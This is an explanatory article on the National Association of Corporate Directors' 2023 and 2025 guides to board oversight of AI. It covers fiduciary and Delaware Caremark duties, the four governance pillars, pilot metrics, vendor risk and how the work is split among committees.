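# The National Association of Corporate Directors' Director Essentials guides on AI and board governance

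## The two guides and the board duties they build on

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) is the main membership body for company directors in the United States. Its Director Essentials series includes two short guides to overseeing artificial intelligence, "AI and Board Governance" (September 2023) and "Implementing AI Governance" (September 2025). Both are for directors who have little time, often have no technical background, and need to know what to ask. Most of their companies buy and use AI tools, and few develop any.

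Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company with other managers. In his 1996 opinion *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, listed the acts that the law requires the board itself to authorize: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, the appointment and pay of the chief executive, and other acts of that weight. Officers and employees make nearly all other decisions, and the board oversees their work. Helmuth Ludwig, a business professor and company director who co-wrote the 2025 guide, calls this "nose in, hands off" in Overby's *A Framework for AI Governance as Boards Shift Focus* (2026), an interview with him and his co-author Benjamin van Giffen.

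Boards do much of this oversight through standing committees, which are permanent subgroups of directors. A typical board has three. The audit committee oversees the accounts and usually the company's risks, the compensation committee handles pay and talent, and the nominating and governance committee looks for new directors and oversees how the board itself is run.

### The publishers and the 2023 guide

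NACD trains and certifies directors and publishes research for them. It had more than 23,000 members when the first guide came out. Its partner on both guides is the Data & Trust Alliance, a nonprofit that chief executives of large companies formed in 2020 to develop and adopt responsible data and AI practices. *AI and Board Governance* (2023) lists thirteen of the Alliance's members, including Walmart, Pfizer, General Motors, IBM and Meta. Former heads of American Express and IBM chair the Alliance.

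IBM and Meta stand out on that list because they develop AI models. The guide's AI primer names both, along with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, as companies where generative models emerged, and five of the guide's 39 footnotes cite a paper on data quality that the Alliance wrote with IBM. A director whose company buys from IBM or Meta may want to know about the connection, though it is not evidence that either company shaped the advice.

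NACD credits the 2023 guide to its own staff and the Alliance's. The fourteen-page guide is mostly introductory. It opens with a case for dedicated AI governance, explains machine learning in a page, and surveys opportunities and risks. It then covers six areas for the board's attention: data quality, capital allocation, management's governance framework, ethics, the workforce and regulatory compliance. It ends with a checklist of questions.

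### Where the four pillars came from

The second guide is more practical. Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) wrote *Implementing AI Governance* with Alliance staff to help boards build an agenda, find the right expertise and focus on the topics that matter. Dylan Sandlin manages NACD's material on digital and cybersecurity governance, and van Giffen is an information-systems researcher at the University of Liechtenstein. The guide organizes oversight under four pillars: AI strategy, capital allocation, AI risks and technology competency. Each pillar includes recommended practices, a deployment scenario, lists of green and red flags, and a few indicators to track.

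Ludwig and van Giffen told Overby that they began work on the pillars early in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They started from hypotheses, interviewed directors, looked at best practices, and then defined and tested a framework. The framework appeared in van Giffen and Ludwig's *How Boards of Directors Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in *MIS Quarterly Executive*, a journal on information systems for managers. They also discussed it with about 300 directors at NACD's annual summit that year. Two years later they revised it with NACD, adding questions for boards to ask and the green and red flags.

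Van Giffen said the research drew on around 100 boards, counting all those on which the directors the researchers spoke to sat. He links that figure to the original search for relevant topics, but Overby's introduction links it to the later revision, so it is hard to tell how much new evidence went into the 2025 guide. Ludwig said the later work "confirmed" the framework as a helpful structure. The people who wrote the framework made that judgment themselves, and they describe directors finding it useful for discussion. That is a reasonable test of a discussion aid, but it doesn't test whether boards that use the framework oversee AI better.

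According to its authors, the framework kept the same pillars but changed its emphasis. Ludwig recalled that in 2022 directors discussed AI almost exclusively as a risk, partly because many articles at the time were about reputational damage. He thought this was natural because directors' first responsibility is to protect the company's assets. More directors now see AI as an opportunity, often to cut costs and increasingly to change strategy. He called this shift from risk to strategy the framework's most important change, and added that taking no risks with AI is the biggest risk.

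The two guides partly support his view. In the 2025 guide, strategy and capital come first and risk comes third. Ethics and regulatory compliance, which had their own headings in 2023, have become one item in the audit committee's list of tasks. But NACD had already told directors in 2023 not to "focus exclusively on risks", and had called losing sight of value to customers a common pitfall of technology governance, so the change between the guides was in relative emphasis.

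### AI as part of duties that boards already have

Both guides treat AI oversight as part of directors' existing duties. Fiduciary duty is a director's legal obligation to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders, and NACD argues that AI's opportunities and risks both fall under it. A board that already oversees cybersecurity, privacy and compliance can apply the same habits to AI. A large purchase of AI is a capital investment and deserves the same scrutiny as any other. If AI could change the company's business model, it belongs in the discussion of strategy. Two years later, Sandlin and colleagues make the same connection, calling risk oversight a core fiduciary responsibility and tying all four pillars to fiduciary duties.

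On ethics, NACD goes further than the law. It starts from the board's duty to oversee ethics and compliance and concludes that the board has "an obligation" to check that the company's AI is trustworthy, which includes being reliable, secure, explainable and fair. That list comes from a risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and companies adopt the framework voluntarily, as the guide notes elsewhere. A board may have excellent reasons to hold its company to that standard, but its duty to oversee compliance with the law does not by itself require it to.

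NACD argues that AI needs governance of its own, even though the board's duties are old, because many existing practices assume that a person makes the judgment, whereas a trained AI system can propose choices without human input. It also cites three features of the technology and its setting.

The first is speed and scale. AI improves quickly, so the model a company chose a few months ago may already be obsolete, and it produces results, including errors, in volumes that no human team could match. NACD also describes models as evolving while people use them. That is misleading for most language models, which stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. For a company that buys its AI, changes will more often come through a supplier's update, and the board may not hear about it.

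The second is opacity. Often nobody can explain how a model got from its inputs to a given output, so affected customers struggle to challenge a decision and the company struggles to check that the system is working as it should. The lawyers Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, treat this as a legal problem too. They write that a black-box system makes it harder for the company to monitor the system, work out afterwards what went wrong, and reassure a regulator or a court.

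Third, NACD found no consistent regulation for boards to follow. In September 2023 the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal, and the guide's main American example was a New York City law requiring bias audits of hiring tools. In an older field, a board can take much of its agenda from existing rules, but for AI, NACD wanted boards to work out with management what rules were coming and to stay ahead of them.

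### What Delaware law requires

Most large US public companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts largely set the legal minimum for their boards. The duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after Allen's opinion, is the part of fiduciary duty that matters most here.

Caremark, a health-care company, was under federal investigation over its payments to doctors. The law forbade paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. The company faced indictments and agreed to pay private insurers and other payors $98.5 million. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that the directors should have noticed and stopped the conduct. The two sides settled and asked Allen to approve the terms.

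In the *Caremark* opinion, Allen separated two ways directors might be liable for a loss. The first is a bad decision. Under the business judgment rule, a court asks only whether the board followed a rational process or acted in good faith, even if the judge thinks the decision was stupid. The second is inaction, where the board never considered the matter. A 1963 Delaware ruling had excused directors from running a "corporate system of espionage" when they had no cause for suspicion. Allen read that ruling narrowly. Directors must still try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system designed to bring timely and accurate information to management and the board. They can use their own judgment about how detailed it should be.

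He set a high standard for liability. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reasonable reporting system, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. He reasoned that qualified people are more likely to join boards if they will not be held liable for an honest failure to catch wrongdoing. He found the case against Caremark's own directors extremely weak and approved the settlement.

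The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard ten years later in Stone v. Ritter. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a note by the law firm Morris James, explains that a plaintiff must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place, or that they had a system and consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* adds that without red flags, meaning warnings that reached the board, a court judges good faith by the effort to have a reasonable system, not by the bad outcome. The Delaware court also placed good faith within the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many do, but no company can shield them for disloyalty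 or bad faith. A plaintiff who proves only that a board was negligent will therefore usually recover nothing from its members.

Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) showed that an oversight claim against directors can survive a motion to dismiss. Listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because management had sent the board reports on operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed. According to JD Supra, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for addressing food safety. In the passage reproduced in Justia's *Products Liability Opinion Summaries*, the justices held that Blue Bell's compliance with some of the applicable regulations did not rule out bad faith on the board's part. Food safety is a "mission critical" issue for an ice cream company, and the directors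 needed some way of hearing about it themselves. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual and repeats Allen's description of the claim as possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

Few of these claims reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026 that an $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers in July 2025 was perhaps the first such claim against a public company's director to reach trial. The Blue Bell case went to trial in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how warnings reached them had caused surprise in court.

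The Boeing decision of August 13, 2026 is more useful to a board deciding what to do. After a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in January 2024, shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) describes a complaint with 95 pages of allegations drawn from routine board and committee reports. Judge Morgan Zurn dismissed it. In her view, those reports showed directors doing their duty, and the plaintiffs' theory risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Some of the supposed red flags were unrelated to door plugs, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

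Bongiorno and colleagues wrote on May 14, 2026 that no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim based on failures to oversee AI risk, and lawyers at Akerman reported the same in June in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. The nearest Delaware ruling came in a fraud case over what a company had told investors about its AI product. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick declined to treat those statements as mere sales talk. The ruling leaves open what a board must do to supervise AI.

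### How far the guides go beyond the law

The older cases still suggest where a claim over AI might succeed. If all of a lender's credit decisions depended on one model, and its board had never received a report on whether that model discriminates unlawfully, the lender's position would look much like Blue Bell's. A manufacturer whose staff draft emails with a chatbot would not face a comparable risk. Larkin and colleagues explain that directors have wide discretion over business risks but cannot choose to disobey clear legal rules. The patchy regulation that NACD gave as a reason for more governance therefore also left boards with fewer AI-specific rules to break.

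Both guides recommend much more than this minimum. Sandlin and colleagues want every director to have a foundational knowledge of AI, and they want AI responsibilities written into the charters that define each committee's work. They also suggest that some boards ask management for AI updates monthly or even every two weeks. Delaware law requires none of this. The *Caremark* opinion quotes, with approval, an older judge's remark that directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". Two of the pillars, strategy and capital allocation, mostly concern decisions that the business judgment rule protects. A board that considers AI carefully and decides to wait has not breached its duty of oversight, even if waiting turns out to be a commercial mistake.

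So directors should not read the guides as a statement of what the law requires. In a notice at the front of the 2023 guide, NACD states that it is not providing legal services and refers readers who need legal advice to a qualified professional. The guide's footnotes cite no court decisions. Following the advice would probably still help a board in court, because it calls for regular reports and a committee with a clear assignment, which Blue Bell's board allegedly lacked and Boeing's could show.

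## What the guides tell directors to ask management

The 2023 guide ends with a one-page checklist that a director could take into a meeting. NACD sets out seven steps:

1. Find out which parts of the company use AI, what they use it for, and whether the company built the tools or bought them. Ask whether management knows how employees use public AI tools.
2. Ask management which uses it is exploring, how AI affects strategy and risk, and which gaps in the organization hold the company back.
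3. Bring AI into the board's own discussions of strategy and risk. Settle who reports to the board, how often, and with what metrics.
4. Discuss whether oversight needs to change in six focus areas: data quality, capital allocation, management's governance framework, ethics, the workforce and regulatory compliance.
5. Ask whether the company complies with current AI law and follows what is coming.
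6. Ask which compliance framework the company uses to test its models.
7. Review the board's own expertise, education and committees.

Starting with where the company uses AI makes sense, because most companies already have some, often inside a supplier's service. Step 6 suits companies that develop AI better than those that buy it, because a company that buys a finished tool may never test the underlying model. Its directors would learn more by asking what the supplier tested and what the company checked on its own data before it started using the tool.

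### Six risks and six focus areas

Step 4 is only a list of headings, and the advice behind them is in the guide's earlier pages. Those pages also describe six common risks of AI that are not in the checklist. The table below roughly matches these risks to the focus areas and gives sample questions for illustration. Neither the matching nor the questions come from NACD.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Focus area | A question for management |
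|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Prejudice in the training data or among developers leads to discriminatory results | Data quality, ethics | Have we compared the tool's results for different groups of people? |
| Explainability | Nobody can explain an output, so the people it affects can't challenge it | Ethics | What do we tell a customer whom the system turned down? |
| Privacy | The company trains or runs a model on personal data without the protections the law requires | Regulatory compliance | Which personal data does the tool see, and what allows us to use it? |
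| Security | A system fails or an attacker manipulates it, for instance by prompt injection, which means feeding a model text that overrides its instructions | Governance framework | What happens to orders and payments if this system goes down? |
| Misuse | People use a released model for fraud, malware or disinformation | Governance framework, ethics | What could a customer make our chatbot do? |
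| Model drift | A model begins to work outside its intended use | Governance framework | Who checks the results after launch, and how often? |

NACD tells boards to ask about the data's accuracy, completeness, consistency, uniqueness, origin and fitness for purpose. Management should define a standard for data quality and show the board metrics against it. NACD also wants boards to ask about capital allocation and the workforce, which don't correspond to any of the six risks. These questions cover costs that a technology budget can miss, such as retraining and compliance, and AI's effects on recruiting and the number of employees.

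The advice on ethics is hard to follow literally. NACD wants the board to direct management to use only AI systems with the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including privacy and transparency, but it also warns that features that protect privacy can make an algorithm less transparent. If no available system does well on every characteristic, a director will learn more by asking which one management gave up and who agreed to that.

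### The Three Lines Model

NACD suggests adapting a governance framework that has worked in other parts of the company, such as the Three Lines Model, which is common in audit and cybersecurity. NACD cites *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford.

The model divides the work of managing a risk among three groups. At an insurer that buys a tool for assessing claims, the claims department is the first line. It uses the tool and manages the risks day to day. Risk and compliance staff are the second line. They advise, monitor and challenge the claims department, for example by testing whether the tool treats similar claimants alike. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management. It checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and reports to the board.

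Directors need internal audit because most of them work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The published version of Schuett's paper (2023) describes internal audit as the board's independent ally inside the company. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the model, holds that internal audit can give the board more objective assurance than compliance staff can, whatever the reporting lines. The IIA represents internal auditors, so it has an interest in that view, but the reasoning is sound because compliance staff are part of the management whose decisions they check.

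There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% said their organization followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics point out that compliance staff may see only what the business chooses to show them, and that no one is really in charge when several people share responsibility. Schuett wrote for AI developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mainly about harm to society. A company that buys AI can divide the work the same way, but his advice on fine-tuning models or protecting them from theft is less useful to it.

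NACD's checklist mentions algorithmic auditing as a task that a committee might oversee. It does not tell directors to ask internal audit anything.

### Strategy and capital in the 2025 guide

Sandlin and colleagues start with the board itself. They want directors to agree on why AI is strategically relevant to the company, what the board's role is, and how the board can perform it. Asking why AI is relevant presumes that it is, and one of the question's expected outcomes is agreement that AI needs the board's time. A board that suspects AI hardly matters to its business should first ask whether it does.

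Under the strategy pillar, the guide recommends regular briefings and a place for AI at the board's annual strategy retreat. In one of its examples, a board watched demonstrations of three AI applications, one from its own company, one from a competitor and one from a neighboring industry. Each demonstration covered the inputs the application needed, its results and its measurable benefits. Directors felt more urgency once they saw competitors already using AI. Ludwig acknowledged to Overby that this urgency can go too far. He described directors who read a headline and demand quick action, so that management feels pressure to show them something.

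Most of the strategy flags concern pilots, which are small trials that a company runs before it puts a tool into production, meaning regular use. The green flags include:

- pilots that measure business results, such as revenue or customer satisfaction, as well as technical ones, such as accuracy
- regular reviews that end in a clear decision to continue or stop
- a "realistic threshold" for the share of pilots that reach production, with 15–25% as the example
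- processes that the company has redesigned around AI, where it could have merely automated the old steps

It is a red flag if management describes AI projects in technical terms without naming a business outcome, runs pilots without deciding beforehand what would count as success, or is reluctant to end weak ones. The two performance indicators are the share of pilots that reach production and the revenue or savings the company attributes to AI.

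Under capital allocation, boards should include AI in the annual budget they approve and ask about pilots that would otherwise be too small to come before them. If the company wants to acquire AI through a partnership or a takeover, directors should ask about dependence on the partner and inflated valuations. Sandlin and colleagues want boards to apply the usual scrutiny to AI spending but also to protect early experiments from premature cuts. Ludwig told Overby that boards always ask about the return and may want to cut experiments in a tight quarter. He considers such cuts a mistake when only a few experiments will ever scale. A board could both scrutinize spending and protect experiments by setting aside a fixed sum for experiments and judging larger projects one by one.

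The capital flags are mostly about data. It is a good sign if the company knows where each dataset came from and whether it may legally use it, and a bad sign if departments buy separate analytics tools and build data stores that others can't use. The three indicators are the number of projects that use new data and AI systems, the number of projects that share data between departments, and how long staff wait for access to data. None of these measures money, so a director who wants to know whether the company spends well has to combine the savings figure under strategy with the vendor spending under risks.

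### Third-party tools and shadow AI

For the risks pillar, Sandlin and colleagues want management to add AI to enterprise risk management (ERM), the company-wide process for listing, rating and handling risks. They also want the board to ask for a map of the AI tools in use, showing the data each tool can reach and the controls on that tool. This inventory is a more demanding version of the first step in the 2023 checklist. It includes AI features turned on in software the company already had, which a review of new purchases would miss.

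Suppliers' products power most of the common uses of AI, such as customer support and marketing, and the guide describes four risks that ordinary software purchasing may overlook:

- **Unpredictable performance.** A model can give different answers to the same input, and its results can worsen as the real world moves away from its training data. This is a better account of drift than the one in the 2023 guide.
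- **Opacity.** The buyer may accept a supplier's claims about accuracy without being able to audit or explain the tool's decisions.
- **Training data.** A model can inherit errors, biases and sensitive information that a sales presentation won't reveal.
- **Intellectual property.** It may be unclear who owns the output, or whether it infringes someone's copyright.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) warns that companies are accountable for what third-party AI tools produce and for how vendors process their data. The Data & Trust Alliance, now called the Data & Trusted AI Alliance, has since published the questions for buyers that the 2025 guide announced. According to the Alliance, a buyer starts with baseline questions and goes deeper only where the answers warrant it. The set includes examples of strong vendor responses to help readers without technical training. Companies that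 sell AI are among the Alliance's members, and such companies were also involved in the guides, so a buyer should be ready to add its own questions.

Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without the company's approval or knowledge, bypasses purchasing checks. Ludwig gives the example of an employee who puts confidential information into a public chatbot to prepare for an important meeting. He recommends buying company licenses and educating everyone about the risk.

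One of the guide's indicators is the number of unsanctioned tools found in audits. A company that doesn't look will report zero, then seem to get worse when it starts looking properly. Directors therefore also need to ask how, and how widely, management searched.

### Competency and workforce readiness

The fourth pillar, technology competency, covers managers and employees as well as directors. The board should make sure someone in management is clearly responsible for AI. Heads of business units can answer for their own AI projects while a central leader maintains common rules. For employees, Sandlin and colleagues ask boards to look at training, support and incentives. Support means responding to fears about jobs and to practical problems, such as secrets leaking through prompts, wrong answers spreading into other work, and the time needed to check a tool's output. They also warn that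 automating entry-level jobs may later leave a company short of experienced people and leaders.

The guide lists rising employee trust as AI use grows as a green flag. Its red flags include one-time training and management presenting AI "primarily as headcount reduction or cost-cutting measures". Yet under strategy, it lists lower costs in key areas as a green flag. A company could earn that green flag and avoid the red one by cutting jobs and describing the project differently. Directors should ask management how many jobs it expects to remove, and which ones. The guide's call for transparent workforce planning supports that question, but its two indicators, engagement scores and the training budget, would not show which jobs management expects to remove or how many.

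The advice to link "AI use and success" to career progression needs care too. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. More people tried the assistant, but many stopped at the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later lowered the target to 100, in some branches before others, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%. Repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90% of the drop, useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

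Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported similar behavior at Amazon, where employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. Neither company was following NACD's advice exactly, since NACD refers to success as well as use and recommends that incentives serve the company's goals. But use is much easier to count than success, so a director who hears that AI now affects promotions should ask what the company counts.

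### A worked example

A hypothetical company has run 20 AI pilots, and 2 of them (10%) have reached production. It spends $8 million of its $10 million AI budget (80%) with three vendors.

The 10% rate is below the guide's example range, but it is not yet a red flag. The red flag applies to a company that falls below its threshold and does not understand why its pilots fail. A director would first ask what threshold management set and when, then ask for a list of the other 18 pilots with the start date, test for success and current status of each.

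If 8 of the 20 projects began last month, only 12 have had time to finish, and the 2 that reached production make up 17% of those, which is inside the range. If instead the 18 that haven't reached production have all run for more than a year and management has ended none of them, that points to another red flag, reluctance to stop weak projects. The director should then ask what result would have led management to end one. The rate is also sensitive to single cases, because one more success among the 20 would raise it from 10% to 15%.

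The guide lists the share of the AI budget that goes to the top three vendors as an indicator of vendor concentration, but sets no threshold. It treats lock-in, a limited ability to change vendors, as the red flag. If the share were 80%, a director would ask when the contracts end, what it would cost to move, and whether the company could take its data with it. Another useful question is whether the three vendors' products run on the same developer's model. If they do, one outage or price rise could affect all of them, so the company is more exposed than the 80% share alone would indicate.

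The other $2 million has to pay for the rest of the AI budget. If that includes training and data work, the director has reason to ask whether the company is paying for tools its employees aren't ready to use.

### The limits of the indicators

The 15–25% range is the only numerical benchmark in the guide's lists of flags. Sandlin and colleagues offer it as an example and give no source, but a busy director may well remember it as a standard.

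Other figures do little to support it. Ludwig told Overby that, according to a 2025 MIT report, 95% of generative AI projects did not scale. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) quotes the report's numbers for enterprise-grade systems, which count organizations rather than projects. Of all organizations, 60% evaluated such a system, 20% reached a pilot and 5% reached production, which is 25% of those that reached a pilot. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025, and a quarter said they had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. Many companies therefore report rates well above the range, and nothing in these surveys shows that companies inside it manage AI better.

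The rate is also ambiguous. A low rate may come from useful experiments, since Ludwig expects most experiments to fail and wants them to fail quickly. A company can reach a high rate by choosing easy pilots, or by calling a tool "in production" when only a handful of people use it. If executives' pay depends on the rate, they have a reason to do both.

Management also supplies most of the figures. Savings attributed to AI are especially easy to overstate because they depend on an estimate of what the work would have cost without it.

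The guide partly addresses these problems. It calls for companies to set thresholds for success before a pilot starts, and it insists that the board keep its independent judgment. Thresholds help most if directors see them in advance, because management then can't pick a test that the results happen to pass. Independent judgment is harder to exercise when only management has seen the underlying data, and none of the 2025 flags covers whether anyone else has checked it. The Three Lines Model from the 2023 guide would help here. The board could ask internal audit to take a few of the pilots that management counts as successes and find out how many people use them, what they save, and how management arrived at its figures.

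## How the guides divide the work between the full board and its committees

In its 2023 checklist, NACD asks which committee will have primary oversight of AI, "if any", and leaves the choice to each board. It suggests assigning the work according to the strengths of existing committees. One might oversee risk and another the effects on the workforce, while algorithmic auditing and regulatory compliance go to whichever committees suit them best. NACD says the board should then check whether the committees' charters need to change.

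A company that barely uses AI may well not need a lead committee. But NACD gave no example of how to divide the work, so a board that wanted to divide it had little to copy.

### The division in the 2025 guide

Sandlin and colleagues provide the missing sample. They want every standing committee's charter to cover AI, while the full board remains responsible for strategy. The table summarizes how they divide the work.

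| Who | AI duties |
|---|---|
| Full board | Agree on why AI matters to the company; discuss AI strategy; approve AI spending in the annual budget; follow AI risks through regular updates; maintain a basic knowledge of AI |
| Audit committee | Check what the company tells investors about AI; bring AI into ERM; review cybersecurity, privacy and data protection; monitor AI spending and its financial effects; oversee AI ethics and legal compliance |
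| Compensation and human capital committee | Review how AI affects pay and incentives; set AI-related targets; compare pay for AI specialists with the market; assess plans for hiring and retraining |
| Nominating and governance committee | Track directors' AI skills and verify their credentials; arrange education; update all committee charters; include AI in board evaluations and in succession plans for directors and the chief executive |

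Even where a committee oversees enterprise risk management (ERM), the guide says the full board should still hear about AI risks, for example in a yearly ERM report from management. Elsewhere it suggests monthly updates on AI projects. A board that followed both examples exactly would hear about progress every month but get a full account of the risks only once a year. Briefings from AI risk experts, which the guide also recommends, could fill some of that gap.

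The audit committee checks that the company tells investors about material AI risks, and it guards against AI washing, which means exaggerating what the company's AI can do. If a draft annual report claims that AI sets a retailer's prices, the committee can ask management how many prices the AI sets and how often staff override them. Audit committees already question management about the accounts in much the same way.

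The compensation committee's less obvious task is to revisit targets that predate AI. If a new tool lets a support team handle twice as many requests, an old bonus target may reward managers for work the software does.

The nominating and governance committee records directors' AI skills in the skills matrix, a table of each director's expertise. The matrix helps only if the board uses it to recruit directors. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Of these, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills, but only 27% considered specialized expertise, such as AI or cybersecurity, very important in choosing the next director. Fit with the board's culture was very important to 81%.

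PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) divides the work much as NACD does, but it gives the nominating and governance committee the company's communication with investors about AI, which overlaps with the disclosure work NACD assigns to the audit committee. Ludwig told Overby that the compensation committee could address succession, but the guide Ludwig co-wrote assigns the chief executive's succession to the nominating and governance committee. Either arrangement can work as long as the charters specify which committee is responsible.

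### How often the board hears about AI, and from whom

Many boards meet quarterly, which Sandlin and colleagues consider too slow for AI. They suggest updates every month or every two weeks, which would come as reports between meetings. Van Giffen told Overby that one session a year is not enough.

A report every two weeks might suit a company that is rebuilding its main business around AI. A company with a handful of purchased tools would have little to report that often, and directors who follow every pilot that closely may start managing the pilots themselves. Such a company could report to the board quarterly, and immediately if a tool causes serious harm or a supplier changes an important product.

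The annual strategy retreat gives directors more time. Sandlin and colleagues suggest using it for a briefing on competitors, a review of the company's own AI use, and demonstrations or workshops. They also recommend less structured conversations about the future, perhaps over dinner before a board meeting, with an outside speaker.

The guides warn against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. This can happen without bad intent when management chooses which projects to present, picks the measures and writes the report, and the directors then ask questions about what they are shown. The guides' main protections are that the board chooses topics for future briefings and hears from outside experts as well as internal ones. But the guides also tell the board to agree on the schedule with the chief executive. One rough check is whether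 the board has recently received a report on an AI matter that management had not offered to discuss.

An earlier NACD report, Kenny and Denzel's *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, makes firmer suggestions. It sets out the ten recommendations of NACD's 2024 Blue Ribbon Commission, which studied technology. NACD appoints a commission of directors, investors and other specialists each year to study a problem that boards face. One recommendation is that the audit committee review internal audit's examination of how the company governs its data, which gives directors a source independent of management. The commission also wants boards to notice who presents on technology. If only technology executives do, the chief executive and other leaders may not be treating it as a concern of the whole company.

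### Following one hiring tool through the board

Suppose a retailer with stores in New York City wants to buy a tool that ranks job applicants. NACD noted in 2023 that many human resources departments already used AI to screen candidates.

The full board may never vote on a pilot of an AI tool, because the price is probably far below the amount that requires board approval. Kenny and Denzel warn that pilots often go unreviewed for this reason, and suggest that boards also consider non-financial triggers, such as the effect on customers and employees. Without such a trigger, directors would first learn of the tool from the inventory of AI systems that the 2025 guide tells them to request. They would then be mainly interested in how it fits the company's workforce plans.

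The audit committee would ask whether the company has the bias audit that New York City requires, how it protects applicants' data, and where the hiring tool appears in its enterprise risk management (ERM). If the company tells investors that AI makes its hiring free of bias, the committee should ask for proof.

The compensation and human capital committee would want to know whether the tool finds the people the company needs and how it affects entry-level hiring. It might also ask whether recruiters earn bonuses for filling jobs quickly, which would give them a reason to accept the tool's ranking without checking it. The nominating and governance committee's job is to make sure that the charters assign oversight of the tool to someone else and that directors know enough to question the answers they get.

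The audit committee oversees bias as a legal risk, and the compensation committee oversees it as a workforce problem. Human resources might answer the same questions twice, which wastes some time, but it would be worse if neither committee asked because each assumed the other had.

Changes by the vendor are easier to miss. A bias audit covers the version the auditor tested, and the vendor may update the model a month later. Sandlin and colleagues discuss vendor risk at length under the risks pillar, but their list of committee duties doesn't mention vendors. Vendor risk presumably belongs to the audit committee through ERM, but a board that copied the list into its charters would omit it. A board could also overlook accuracy, since a tool can treat all groups alike and still turn away good applicants from every one of them.

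This example has both gaps and overlaps, although Sandlin and colleagues write that their framework "avoids" them. The board can fix them by choosing one lead committee for each important use of AI and sending the other committee the same report. For this tool, the audit committee could lead because the law sets a specific requirement, and the head of human resources would have to tell that committee about any major update to the tool.

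### Audit committee, technology committee or full board

The audit committee is a natural place for AI risk because it often oversees enterprise risk management already and works with internal audit. The usual objection is that it has too much to do. In Corporate Board Member's *The Board's New AI Mandate*, Roosevelt Giles, an investor and adviser on cyber strategy, warns that adding AI and cybersecurity to an "already oversubscribed" agenda risks a failure of process and more exposure to Caremark claims. He would create a technology or data committee that oversees AI, cybersecurity, data and digital transformation together and reports to the full board.

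His legal point is weak, because directors who receive and discuss reports, even if overworked, are far from acting in the bad faith that a plaintiff must prove. His practical point is stronger. Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, produced with the Center for Audit Quality, draws on a survey of nearly 250 audit committee chairs and members. In it, 82% of respondents described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited, and 70% named technology, including AI, as the skill their committee most needed.

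Those answers are more about inexperience and missing skills than lack of time, though. Unless the board recruited others, a new committee would draw on the same directors and so would not fix either problem. It could still spread the work more evenly by using directors who don't sit on the audit committee.

The 2025 guide does not directly answer the overload objection. It gives the audit committee five new duties without proposing that it drop any old ones. However, it assigns pay, talent and board skills elsewhere, and says clear charters should help committees use their time efficiently. It also offers a separate technology committee as an option if the board's annual evaluation reveals a need for one, but gives no criteria for judging that need.

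The 2024 commission is more helpful on this choice. It considers a technology committee particularly useful when a company faces significant disruption or is undertaking a major digital transformation. The committee can study the technology in detail and question management about it, and investors can see from its existence that the board is paying attention. Boards that don't want a full committee can set up a subcommittee or an advisory board of outside experts. By the commission's criteria, an insurer that is rebuilding its claims business around AI has a case for a technology committee, but a retailer that has bought a few AI tools probably doesn't.

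Whatever committee structure a board uses, the commission holds that technology strategy "is and should always be a full-board responsibility". It also wants each standing committee to have recurring technology duties where relevant, so NACD's 2025 division of work largely applies its 2024 position to AI. Other directors may stop following the subject once a specialist committee exists. One commissioner described a board whose other members routinely sat in on the technology committee's meetings, which keeps everyone informed but uses up much of the time the committee was supposed to save.

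Ludwig objects most strongly to leaving AI to a single expert director. He told Overby that this would be like recruiting an investment banker and letting that person make every decision about mergers, which no board would do. According to the guide, too, a board can't simply rely on the AI expertise of one director or one committee. Kenny and Denzel add that relying on one expert director puts an unfair burden on that person and may set a precedent for reserving seats for other specialties.

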